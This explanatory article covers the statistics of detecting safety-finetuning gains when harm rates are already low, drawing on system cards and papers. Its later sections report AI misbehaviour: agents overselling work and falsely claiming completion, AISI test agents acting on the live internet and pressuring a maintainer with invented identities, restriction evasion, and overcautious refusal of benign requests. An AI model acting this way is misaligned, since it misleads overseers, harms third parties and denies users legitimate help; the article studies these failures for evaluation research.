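# Measuring the gains from safety finetuning when a model's baseline harm rate is already low

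## What is a baseline harm rate, and how low is it in current models?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Its developer trains it in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text, after which it can continue almost any document but does not consistently answer questions. In instruction tuning, the developer trains it on example requests with good answers, and often on ratings of competing answers, until it behaves as an assistant. Safety finetuning is further training to reduce undesired behaviour, such as giving a poisoner practical help or misleading the person who set a task. Instruction tuning data often contains refusals of dangerous requests, so a model may already be quite cautious before any dedicated safety finetuning begins.

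A low baseline harm rate makes the benefit of safety finetuning hard to measure. To find out whether a method works, researchers test the model before and after finetuning, and call the earlier version the baseline. If the baseline misbehaves in four out of ten test cases, a good method can remove many failures, and a small test will show the change. But when the baseline misbehaves in one case out of a hundred, even a perfect method can remove only that one failure, and a test of ordinary size may not show whether it did.

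### What goes into a harm rate

The harm rate is the share of test cases in which a model shows a specified undesired behaviour, under a stated set of prompts and scoring rule. If an evaluator sends a model 1,000 dangerous requests and a judge labels 12 of the responses as harmful, the harm rate is 1.2%. The judge, which applies the scoring rule, can be a person, a second language model or a small classifier.

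The baseline harm rate depends on the model, the prompts and the scoring rule. A stricter judge would count more than 12 of the same responses as harmful, and more deceptive prompts would draw more harmful responses from the same model. The rate can also change with the system prompt, the standing instructions that companies usually place before every conversation, and, for many models, with whether the model reasons at length before it answers. Changing either setting leaves the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, the same.

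The choice of what counts as one test case can also change the baseline harm rate. Some evaluators count single answers, others count whole conversations, and others count the complete run of an agent, meaning a model that works through a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. If 1% of a model's answers are harmful, independently of one another, almost 10% of its ten-answer conversations will contain at least one harmful answer, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.096.

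Developers often report a model's rate of harmless responses instead of its harm rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a harmless response rate, the share of prompts where the response did not facilitate the requested harm. Opus 5 scored 96.34%, so its harm rate on that test was 3.66%. Anthropic's other harm rates below are calculated the same way.

### Absolute and relative reductions

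If the baseline model has a harm rate of p₀ and the newly trained model has a rate of p₁, the absolute reduction is p₀ − p₁, in percentage points, and the relative reduction is (p₀ − p₁)/p₀. A fall from 40% to 20% and a fall from 1% to 0.5% are both relative reductions of 50%, but the absolute reductions are 20 points and half a point. On a test of 1,000 prompts, the expected number of harmful responses would drop from 400 to 200 in the first case and from 10 to 5 in the second.

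The smaller drop can still be worth having. If a company's model receives a million dangerous requests, halving a 1% rate prevents 5,000 harmful responses. But a drop of half a percentage point is hard to measure because few responses change. When the baseline count is 10 harmful responses, a single changed label moves the relative reduction by 10 percentage points, compared with a quarter of a point when the count is 400.

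Chance also makes a low harm rate hard to measure, because a model's answers vary from run to run and any set of prompts is only a sample of those the evaluator could have written. The true rate is the rate the model would show over an unlimited supply of such prompts. In a binomial calculation, which treats every prompt as an independent draw, a model with a true rate of exactly 1% would produce five or fewer harmful responses to 1,000 prompts in about one test out of fifteen. An evaluator who counts five after the training might therefore be looking at a model that has not changed. Chance could not plausibly explain a fall from 400 to 200.

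A confidence interval is a range around an observed rate. Under the usual 95% convention, if the test were repeated many times, 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate. A difference between two models is statistically significant if a gap at least that large would seldom arise, usually less than 5% of the time, between models with the same true rate. Power is the probability that a test finds a statistically significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. It rises with the number of prompts and falls as the difference shrinks, so reliably detecting a change of half a percentage point takes thousands of prompts.

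Measured differences between training methods also shrink as harm rates approach zero, which researchers call a floor effect. Suppose one method removes half of a model's harmful responses and another removes nine-tenths. From a baseline of 40%, they reduce the harm rate to 20% and 4%, a gap of 16 percentage points. From a baseline of 1%, they reduce it to 0.5% and 0.1%, a gap of 0.4 points. Headroom is the gap between the baseline's score and the best score attainable on a given test. It can be smaller than the baseline harm rate, because a judge that sometimes marks acceptable answers as harmful will give even a faultless model a score above zero.

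### Harm rates in system cards and in research

Many of the published figures come from system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's main test consists of harmful requests, with no follow-up, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The company runs it once through the API, the interface for software developers, without a system prompt, and once with the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer product. The harm rates in the table are derived from Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

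| Model | Harm rate on the API | Harm rate on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% (± 0.73) | 0.47% (± 0.08) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% (± 0.16) | 1.46% (± 0.14) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% (± 0.15) | 0.80% (± 0.07) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% (± 0.21) | 0.46% (± 0.07) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.91% (± 0.20) | not available there |

The company ran these tests without the real-time monitoring it adds to its public products, so the rates reflect only the models and their system prompts. All of the rates are low in the everyday sense, but measuring an improvement is a different problem in each column. Fable 5.1 had the same weights and reasoned before answering in both settings, yet its harm rate was about eleven times as high on the API as on claude.ai. Further safety training could lower its rate by more than five percentage points on the API and by less than half a point on claude.ai.

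The harm rate also depends on the scoring rule, and a more lenient rule would lower the 5.33% without any training. Requests about illegal drugs account for most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API. The model typically refused the explicit request, then gave related practical details, saying it aimed to reduce harm. Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative and notes that many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use.

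The reported rate can change even for the same model in the same product. Anthropic reported a rate of 1.49% for Fable 5 on claude.ai in July and 0.46% in September, while the API rate was 3.06% both times. Anthropic attributes such shifts in older models' results to routine updates of its evaluations. If a new safety method had produced the same drop on claude.ai, its developers could have claimed a 69% relative reduction.

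For this reason, comparisons between cards are risky. Anthropic reported a harm rate of 0.36% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, a tenth of the figure for Opus 5, and 1.24% for the even earlier Claude Opus 4.1 in an English-only run. The company has changed the evaluation since then, so the tenfold difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 doesn't show a tenfold decline in safety. Comparisons within one card are more reliable. In the July card, Opus 5 did somewhat worse than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, at 3.66% against 2.54% on the API.

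Academic researchers also find low rates in much smaller models, though not in every domain. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, tested four openly available models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. They asked each model 1,000 questions in each of three domains, and a language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for misalignment, with 70 as the threshold. Before any finetuning by the researchers, the models gave misaligned answers to between 0.6% and 3.4% of the questions on gender equality and between 0.2% and 2.4% of those on privacy. The rates for physical safety were higher, at 6.3% and 6.9% for the two Qwen models and 20.9% and 25.8% for the two Llama models. A study of safety finetuning on the Llama models would therefore have almost no room to show a gain in privacy but a great deal in physical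 safety.

A model with a low harm rate may not keep it after further finetuning. Bakman and colleagues then finetuned the models on answers that were acceptable in context, such as advice on selecting farm animals by sex. Afterward, one of the Llama models gave misaligned answers to 51.1% of the questions about gender equality among people, up from 3.4%. The same finetuned model scored 1.8% and 0.4% on two general tests of alignment, so an evaluator who ran only those tests would have recorded a low harm rate and missed the failures on gender equality.

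### Why developers added harder tests

OpenAI had long tested its models on a standard set of requests for disallowed content. In its GPT-5 system card, it reported that recent models scored close to perfectly on this set, so the results no longer gave a useful signal of incremental changes in safety. Evaluators call such a test saturated. OpenAI planned to stop publishing these results and replace them with Production Benchmarks, a more challenging set of conversations modelled on real use of its products.

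OpenAI was more open in its later cards about how it chose the conversations. In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, it stated that it had built the benchmarks around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It repeated the warning in its May 2026 card for GPT-5.5 Instant. A model can therefore fail often on the Production Benchmarks and very rarely in ordinary use without either figure being wrong.

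Anthropic gave a similar reason when it tested Opus 4.6. Its single-request evaluations were nearly saturated, which made them less useful for finding changes in behaviour, although they could still detect a clear regression. The company kept these evaluations, which used 6,000 handwritten prompts, and added an experimental set. For the new set, it generated 5,000 harmful and 5,000 benign prompts in each of 14 policy areas, 140,000 in all. It then made the harmful requests less explicit and added elaborate justifications or academic framing to the benign ones.

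Making the harmful requests more difficult had little effect on the harm rate. Opus 4.6 had a harm rate of 0.82% on the new set and 0.36% on the standard one, and Anthropic called the differences between the two evaluations marginal. But Anthropic ran the new set only in English, and the model's harm rate on the standard prompts in English was 0.89%. So in English, Opus 4.6 did no worse on the requests that were meant to be harder, though the standard set also included a category on high-yield explosives that the new one lacked.

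On the new set of 70,000 harmful prompts, Opus 4.6 had a harm rate of 0.82% and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, had a rate of 0.72%. The set was large enough to make this 0.1-percentage-point difference statistically significant, but reviewers who read the responses found no meaningful difference in safety between the two models. Statistical significance depends on the number of prompts as well as the size of the difference, so a significant result may be too small to act on, and a small test can miss a difference that matters.

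For benign requests, the undesired behaviour is refusing a question that deserves an answer. On the standard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.09% of benign requests and Opus 4.6 refused 0.68%, so Sonnet 4.5 looked less overcautious. On the harder set, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% and Opus 4.6 only 0.04%. Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat a long, detailed justification as a sign of deceit, a tendency that the plain prompts of the standard set seldom triggered. A researcher who had seen only the standard results might well have concluded that Sonnet 4.5 had no room to improve on overrefusal.

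### Where the rates are not low

Tests with longer conversations find failures that single-request tests miss. Anthropic has policy experts describe a user with a persona, an objective and a set of tactics, and a Claude model then plays that user. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. On the API, Opus 5 gave no harmful responses to single requests about child safety but failed in 14% of the conversations. On suicide and self-harm, it responded harmfully to 0.72% of single requests and failed in 31% of conversations, with a margin of error of nine points. With the claude.ai system prompt, the conversation failure rates fell to 1% and 10% respectively. Part of the increase from single requests to conversations comes from the grading, because behaving appropriately throughout a conversation is a broader standard than withholding harmful help in one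 answer. The increase is still large, and judging by single requests alone, these areas would seem to need almost no further work.

These tests all concern users who ask for something they should not have. A model can also fail on a legitimate request by doing the work badly and concealing it. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that this is common. It draws mainly on its author's work with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On large, difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, he found that the models oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. When he gave Opus 4.5 a small research project that included reproducing a published paper, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. When he asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically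 admitted at once that it had not.

The essay gives no harm rate because its author did not count failures against a fixed number of tasks. He also concedes that his usage is unusual, since he often leaves agents running unsupervised on problems at the limit of their ability, and he expects fewer such failures in closely supervised, routine programming. He had not seen the models tell direct and obviously intentional lies. His observations are still relevant to reading system cards. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's own descriptions of the two models would lead a reader to expect far better conduct. The author attributes part of the discrepancy to his unusual usage and part to Anthropic fitting its models too closely to its own metrics and internal experience, and he leaves the rest unexplained. Newer models may have improved. He thought it about 70% likely that the behaviour would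 diminish greatly within a year on tasks like his, and in September Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely to have completed a task.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has counted another kind of agent failure. It ran seven models 122 times on simulated computer networks, where each agent had to solve a hacking challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

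Ten runs out of 122 is a harm rate of 8.2%, but the rate differed widely between models. AISI recorded one of the ten in 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and the other nine in 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%). If those 43 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 35%. They were not fully independent, since some agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind.

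The conditions were also very different from ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It had not told the agents to stay off the live internet, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

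Mythos 5 appears in several of these tests, so its rates can be set side by side. The rate for agent runs is calculated from AISI's counts. The others come from Anthropic's tests, all run without a system prompt.

| Undesired behaviour of Claude Mythos 5 | One test case | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around restrictions, in monitored internal use | one completion | comparable to Opus 5's, which was under 0.01% |
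| Harmful answers on child safety | one answer | 0% |
| Harmful answers on suicide and self-harm | one answer | 0.33% |
| Harmful answers across all policy areas | one answer | 2.91% |
| Inappropriate conduct on child safety | one conversation | 11% |
| Unsanctioned action on the live internet | one agent run | 21% |
| Inappropriate conduct on suicide and self-harm | one conversation | 46% |

Whether a baseline is low depends on both the model and the test. Mythos 5's harm rate on single requests about child safety is so low that further training could not measurably reduce it, but in long conversations about self-harm, a method that halved its failures would lower the rate by 23 percentage points.

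## How many test cases does it take to detect a small reduction?

At a baseline harm rate of 1%, an evaluator needs about 4,670 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a method that halves the rate. At a baseline of 40%, about 80 prompts per model are enough. Both numbers come from a standard formula for comparing two proportions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives a more general version for language model tests. In the simplest case, each model answers its own random set of n prompts, once per prompt, and a judge labels every response correctly.

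### The sample-size formula

Suppose a harmful response scores 1 and a harmless one scores 0. If a model's true harm rate is p, the variance of a single score, a measure of how widely scores scatter around their average, is p(1 − p). The measured harm rate is the average of n scores, so its variance is p(1 − p)/n. When two measurements are independent, the variance of the difference between them is the sum of their variances. For a baseline with true rate p₀ and a finetuned model with true rate p₁, the variance of the measured difference is therefore

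[p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / n

The square root of this quantity is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured difference and the true one.

With enough prompts, measured differences follow the bell-shaped normal distribution closely. Two models with the same true rate then differ by more than 1.96 standard errors, in either direction, only 5% of the time, so 1.96 standard errors is the threshold for statistical significance. If the true difference lay exactly on that threshold, the measured difference would fall short of it half the time, and the power would be 50%. For 80% power, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.80 in total. Setting p₀ − p₁ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

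n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84 before rounding. The table applies the formula to a method that halves the harm rate.

| Baseline harm rate | Rate after finetuning | Prompts per model | Expected harmful responses from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 80 | 32 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,670 | 47 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 | 47 |

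Detecting the same proportional reduction takes about ten times as many prompts when the baseline harm rate is 0.1% as when it is 1%. The variance is about ten times smaller at the lower rate, which by itself would cut the number of prompts by a factor of ten. But the difference to be detected is also ten times smaller, and the formula divides by its square, which multiplies the number of prompts by a hundred. For a halving, the formula simplifies to 7.85 × (6/p₀ − 5), which is close to 47/p₀ at low baselines. The evaluator therefore needs enough prompts to draw about 47 harmful responses from the baseline.

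The number of test prompts needed also depends heavily on what share of the failures the method removes. At a 1% baseline, detecting a 90% reduction in failures takes about 1,060 prompts per model. Detecting a 25% reduction takes about 21,800, and a 10% reduction about 148,000.

An evaluator with a fixed set of prompts can rearrange the formula to find the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that the test would detect with a chosen power. With 1,000 prompts per model and a 1% baseline, the minimum detectable effect at 80% power is about 0.92 percentage points. Such a test can reliably detect only methods that remove more than nine-tenths of the failures, and many useful methods would remove fewer.

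Rules of thumb from capability testing are therefore a poor guide when the baseline harm rate is low. Miller gives an example in which detecting a difference of three percentage points takes 969 questions, and suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. That is reasonable advice when models score in the middle of the range, but a baseline harm rate of 1% can fall by at most one point.

A significant result doesn't show that the test was large enough to detect the difference reliably. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 differed significantly on Anthropic's 70,000 harmful prompts. But if their measured rates, 0.1 points apart, were the true ones, 80% power would require about 120,000 prompts per model, and repeated tests of 70,000 would miss the difference about 43% of the time. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports similar cases on public leaderboards.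 In one, two models were 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions, a difference that was just significant by a common test (p = 0.049) but not quite by an exact test (p = 0.054). The benchmark had about half the questions needed to detect a gap of that size with 80% power.

### When finetuning removes every failure

Removing every failure is the largest possible gain, and even that can be hard to demonstrate. The normal approximation is least reliable when one of the counts is zero, so an exact calculation is better in this case.

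Suppose both models answer the same number of prompts, the baseline gives k harmful responses and the finetuned model gives none. If the two models had the same low harm rate, each harmful response would be equally likely to come from either one. The probability that all k came from the baseline would be (1/2)ᵏ, and a two-sided test doubles this to allow for an equally extreme result in the other direction. The resulting probability is 6.25% when k is five and 3.1% when k is six, so only the second result is significant at the 5% level. This is the simplest form of Fisher's exact test. With equal groups and low harm rates, the baseline must give at least six harmful responses for the test to detect a reduction.

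A baseline model with a 1% harm rate would fail six of 600 prompts on average, but about 45% of the time it would fail five or fewer. For an 80% chance of at least six failures, the expected number must be about 7.9, which requires about 790 prompts per model. At a baseline harm rate of 0.1%, it requires about 7,900. With only 300 prompts per model and a 1% baseline harm rate, no safety method could reliably produce a significant improvement, because the baseline model would have too few failures to remove.

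### How much power do existing test suites have?

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight widely used test suites to detect a halving of the harm rate. Kaur assumed a baseline of 1% for every suite, simulated 8,000 pairs of results for each, and counted how often a significance test detected the improvement.

| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
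|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% |

None of the eight benchmarks reached 80% power. The two most cited, HarmBench and AdvBench, are both collections of harmful requests, and each would miss a real halving of the harm rate about four times out of five.

Kaur assumed the 1% harm rate and did not run the suites on any model. In the calculation, the suites differ only in their number of prompts. At an assumed rate of 8%, half of the suites had adequate power. The suites also don't all measure the same thing. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that test for unnecessary refusals, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The percentages show what a test of a given size can detect at a given harm rate, but they don't measure a suite's quality.

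These figures are also somewhat optimistic because Kaur used a one-sided test, which tests only for an improvement and so has a lower threshold. Reaching 80% power takes 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test and 4,670 with a two-sided test. A two-sided test would lower SafetyBench's figure to about 47%. On HarmBench, the model would be expected to give only four harmful responses before finetuning and two after, and an exact two-sided test would detect that halving only about 5% of the time. Even if finetuning removed every failure, the same test would give a significant result about 21% of the time on HarmBench and 42% on AdvBench.

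### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Evaluators usually give both models the same prompts, which lets them compare the models prompt by prompt. This is called a paired comparison. When responses are labeled harmful or harmless, the standard method is McNemar's test, which groups the prompts by outcome. On most prompts, both models respond harmlessly, and on some, both respond harmfully. The remaining prompts, where only one model responds harmfully, are called discordant.

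Only the discordant prompts carry information about which model is better, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, explains. If finetuning made no difference overall, removed failures and new failures would be equally likely, like heads and tails. McNemar's test asks whether the split is too uneven for that. If d is the share of prompts that are discordant, the number of prompts needed is approximately

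n = 7.85 × d / (p₀ − p₁)²

The number of test cases saved depends on how finetuning lowers the harm rate. In each row of the table below, the rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, so out of 10,000 prompts, the baseline fails on 100 and the finetuned model on 50.

| Effect of finetuning | Failures removed per 10,000 prompts | Failures added per 10,000 prompts | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes failures and adds none | 50 | 0 | 1,570 |
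| Removes more failures but adds some | 70 | 20 | 2,830 |
| Leaves failures unrelated to the baseline's | 99.5 | 49.5 | 4,670 |

In the best case, pairing cuts the number of prompts needed to about a third. But if the two models fail on unrelated prompts, pairing saves nothing. This can happen even when a model's weights barely change. For example, if every prompt has the same 1% chance of drawing a harmful response, the failures will mostly fall on different prompts in each run.

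Pairing also doesn't reduce the number of prompts needed to detect a perfect fix. If the finetuned model never fails, every baseline failure becomes a discordant prompt, and the evaluator still needs six of them. The best case in the table works the same way, except that discordant prompts occur half as often. Finetuning removes failures from 0.5% of the prompts and adds none, so by the exact calculation the evaluator needs enough prompts to expect 7.9 removals, or about 1,580.

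Statisticians often express the relation between two models' failures as a correlation, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. The two harm rates limit this correlation. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, a formula in Kotawala's paper gives a maximum of about 0.71, because the other model can fail on at most half of the prompts that the baseline fails. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular tests. Detecting the drop from 1% to 0.5% would take about 3,350 prompts at a correlation of 0.3, and about 2,470 at 0.5.

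Kotawala compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that an unpaired analysis needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. But this result comes from tests of knowledge and reasoning, where some questions are hard for almost every model. Rare harmful responses may depend more on chance, so an evaluator can't assume that pairing will reduce the number of prompts needed by as much without checking how often the same prompts fail twice.

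When few responses change, the changes must strongly favour one model for McNemar's test to detect a difference reliably. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfair treatment, includes an exact calculation of the test's power. With six discordant pairs, about 96% of such pairs must favour the same model for the test to reach 80% power. With twelve, 87% must, and detecting a three-to-one split with the same power takes about 30 discordant pairs. For this reason, the designers raised the number of prompt pairs in their test of refusals from 30 to 50, and they still describe it as able to detect only strong asymmetries.

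*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) studied factors that influence language models' decisions without the models mentioning them. It used McNemar's test on data in which 5% to 20% of the pairs were discordant. The effects it detected ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, so even the smallest was larger than a 1% baseline harm rate.

Many power calculators handle only unpaired comparisons, so a user with paired data may try to correct the output by multiplying it by one minus the correlation. Kotawala shows that this shortcut gives about half the required number of questions with three of the five formulas and tools tested, including the popular G*Power. In one example, it gave 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028. The error comes from mixing two conventions, and the tools' own output is valid for a different calculation.

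### Related prompts and repeated answers

The calculations so far treat every prompt as independent evidence. Real test sets often contain groups of related prompts, such as one dangerous request phrased ten ways. If a model refuses the first phrasing, it will probably refuse the others, so the evaluator learns less from these ten responses than from responses to ten unrelated requests.

The standard correction is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would give the same information. Kaur calculates that even a weak correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.9 for families of 10 and 3.4 for families of 25. An unpaired test that needs 4,670 independent prompts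 would need about 8,900 prompts in families of 10, or about 15,900 in families of 25.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much more a test score can vary when many problems share a template. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems to test a small model, using templates that each yield many variants with different names and numbers. When the 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points.

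The correlation within a template was about 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7, so the 100 problems carried about as much information as 13 independent ones. The ordinary 95% confidence interval did not account for this correlation, and in the concentrated design it contained the score for the full pool of problems only 51% of the time.

Other test sets lose much less information when tasks are drawn from the same source. Qiu also studied a set of software tasks from 12 code repositories, where the correlation within a repository was only about 0.04. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as drawing 26 at random. Results from ten earlier systems predicted this loss for a typical new system to within 3%, except when all the tasks came from a single repository. An evaluator can therefore estimate the design effect from old results before running a new test.

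Translations of the same question also form a family. On a mathematics test that poses 250 questions in 10 languages, Miller found that accounting for this made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error was 3.05 times as large. None of these studies measured the correlation between harmful responses, so their figures show the possible range but can't simply be applied to a safety test.

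Evaluators can also collect several answers to each prompt. Miller separates the variance of a score into variance from the choice of prompts and variance from the randomness of the answers. Repeated answers reduce only the second kind. A second answer would be as informative as a new prompt if every prompt had the same 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer, but it would add nothing if 1% of the prompts always drew a harmful answer and the rest never did.

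Real models probably lie between these extremes. Suppose 2% of prompts draw a harmful answer half the time and the others never do. The harm rate is 1%, and the correlation between answers to the same prompt is about 0.49. Collecting five answers to each of 1,000 prompts gives a design effect of about 3, so the 5,000 answers provide as much information as about 1,680 independent ones. Unlimited answers to the same 1,000 prompts would provide only as much as about 2,020 independent answers, so it is better to collect one answer to each of 5,000 unrelated prompts, which gives 5,000 independent answers.

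Published results for Claude 2 show why it matters whether an evaluation counts prompts or responses. Kaur recounts that Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a reference refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The published figures don't give the rate per response, because Anthropic counted failing prompts, not failing responses. About half of the sampled responses to one flagged prompt failed, which suggests that responses to the same prompt are strongly correlated.

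Repeated answers help more in a paired comparison, because much of the variation between prompts cancels out when both models answer the same ones. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduced the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Miller warns against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, to get a similar benefit. A lower temperature changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. In a safety test, it might also hide a failure that users would still encounter in one answer out of a hundred at the normal setting.

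### Confidence intervals when failures are few

Most published error bars use the same normal approximation as the sample-size formula. The usual 95% interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the measured rate because the true rate is unknown. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows how this fails on small tests. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) If a model has no failures, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width, as if the true rate were known exactly. If it has only a few failures, the lower end of the interval falls below zero. With 1,000 prompts, this happens at one to three failures.

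In the simulations, the true success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. These intervals do much worse when harm rates are low. At a true rate of 1%, a test of 100 prompts has no failures about 37% of the time, and the resulting zero-width interval misses the true rate. Overall, the 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

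Miller recommends the normal approximation for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works when there are thousands. But when failures are rare, the number of failures is a better guide to whether the approximation will work than the number of prompts. By that measure, a test with only five harmful responses is very small, even though it has 1,000 prompts.

Standard statistical software offers several better methods. The Wilson interval contains every candidate rate that a normal-based test would not reject, with the standard error calculated from the candidate rate instead of the measured one. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities, which guarantees at least 95% coverage but tends to make the interval wider than necessary. A Bayesian interval combines the test results with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate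 seems before the test. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one with a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. The table shows all four methods for five harmful responses to 1,000 prompts.

| Method | 95% interval for the harm rate |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.06% to 0.94% |
| Wilson | 0.21% to 1.17% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.16% to 1.16% |
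| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.22% to 1.16% |

The choice of method could change the conclusion. If the baseline's true rate were known to be 1%, the normal approximation would suggest that the model had improved, because the upper end of its interval is 0.94%. The other three intervals include 1%, so under those methods the result would be compatible with no change.

Two models can be compared without the normal approximation by using Fisher's exact test if each model gets different prompts, or an exact version of McNemar's test if both get the same ones. *Biases in the Blind Spot* instead used the Agresti-Caffo interval, which adds a few imaginary observations to each group before calculating the difference. Exact tests are conservative, so they require more prompts. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with Fisher's test takes about 5,060 prompts per model, about 8% more than the normal formula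 gives.

A Bayesian analysis can also estimate the probability that one model is better. Suppose the baseline gives 10 harmful responses out of 1,000 and the finetuned model gives 5 out of 1,000. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.30, far from significant, while a Bayesian calculation with uniform priors gives about a 90% probability that the finetuned model has the lower true rate. These results are compatible because the finetuned model is probably safer, but two models with identical rates would often produce a gap this large.

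The choice of prior matters more when harm is rare. A uniform prior has the same effect as adding one harmful and one harmless response to the data. This barely changes the estimated harm rate when there are 50 failures, but changes it a lot when there are none or one. A uniform prior also gives harm rates above 50% the same probability as rates below it, which few evaluators would believe of a current model. Bowyer and colleagues found that Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide when the prior didn't match the rates that generated the data, but that this error shrank as the number of questions grew.

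### A reduction that was large enough to detect

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 shows a detectable reduction in an already low harm rate. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 and its update, Opus 4.1, on harmful requests in English. Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 97.27% (± 0.43) of them and Opus 4.1 to 98.76% (± 0.29). The harm rate therefore fell from 2.73% to 1.24%, a reduction of 1.49 percentage points, or 55% in relative terms.

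Anthropic doesn't say alongside these results what the ± figures mean or how many responses it collected. The binomial formula implies about 5,500 responses per model if the figures are half-widths of 95% intervals, or about 1,440 if they are standard errors.

The first reading is more likely, because Anthropic labels its error bars as 95% confidence intervals elsewhere in the addendum. The results for benign requests also point to it. Opus 4.1 refused 0.13% (± 0.15) of these requests with standard thinking, and Opus 4 refused 0.01% (± 0.07) with extended thinking, in which the model reasons for longer. For a rate of 0.01%, the simple normal formula gives a margin of about 0.04 points under either reading, which is smaller than the published 0.07. Wilson 95% intervals based on about 2,750 responses in each thinking mode, or 5,500 in total, come within 0.01 points of all the published margins.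 This isn't proof, since other methods could give similar widths, but it would explain why these margins are larger than the rates. A Wilson interval isn't centred on the measured rate, so writing its half-width after a ± sign produces a range that runs below zero.

The improvement is statistically significant whether each model gave 5,500 responses or 1,440. With 5,500, about 150 of Opus 4's responses and about 68 of Opus 4.1's were harmful, a difference of 5.6 standard errors. The 95% interval is about 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points for the absolute reduction and about 40% to 66% for the relative reduction. With 1,440, the difference is still 2.9 standard errors. The harm rate also fell in both thinking modes, from 3.12% to 1.55% with standard thinking and from 2.33% to 0.94% with extended thinking.

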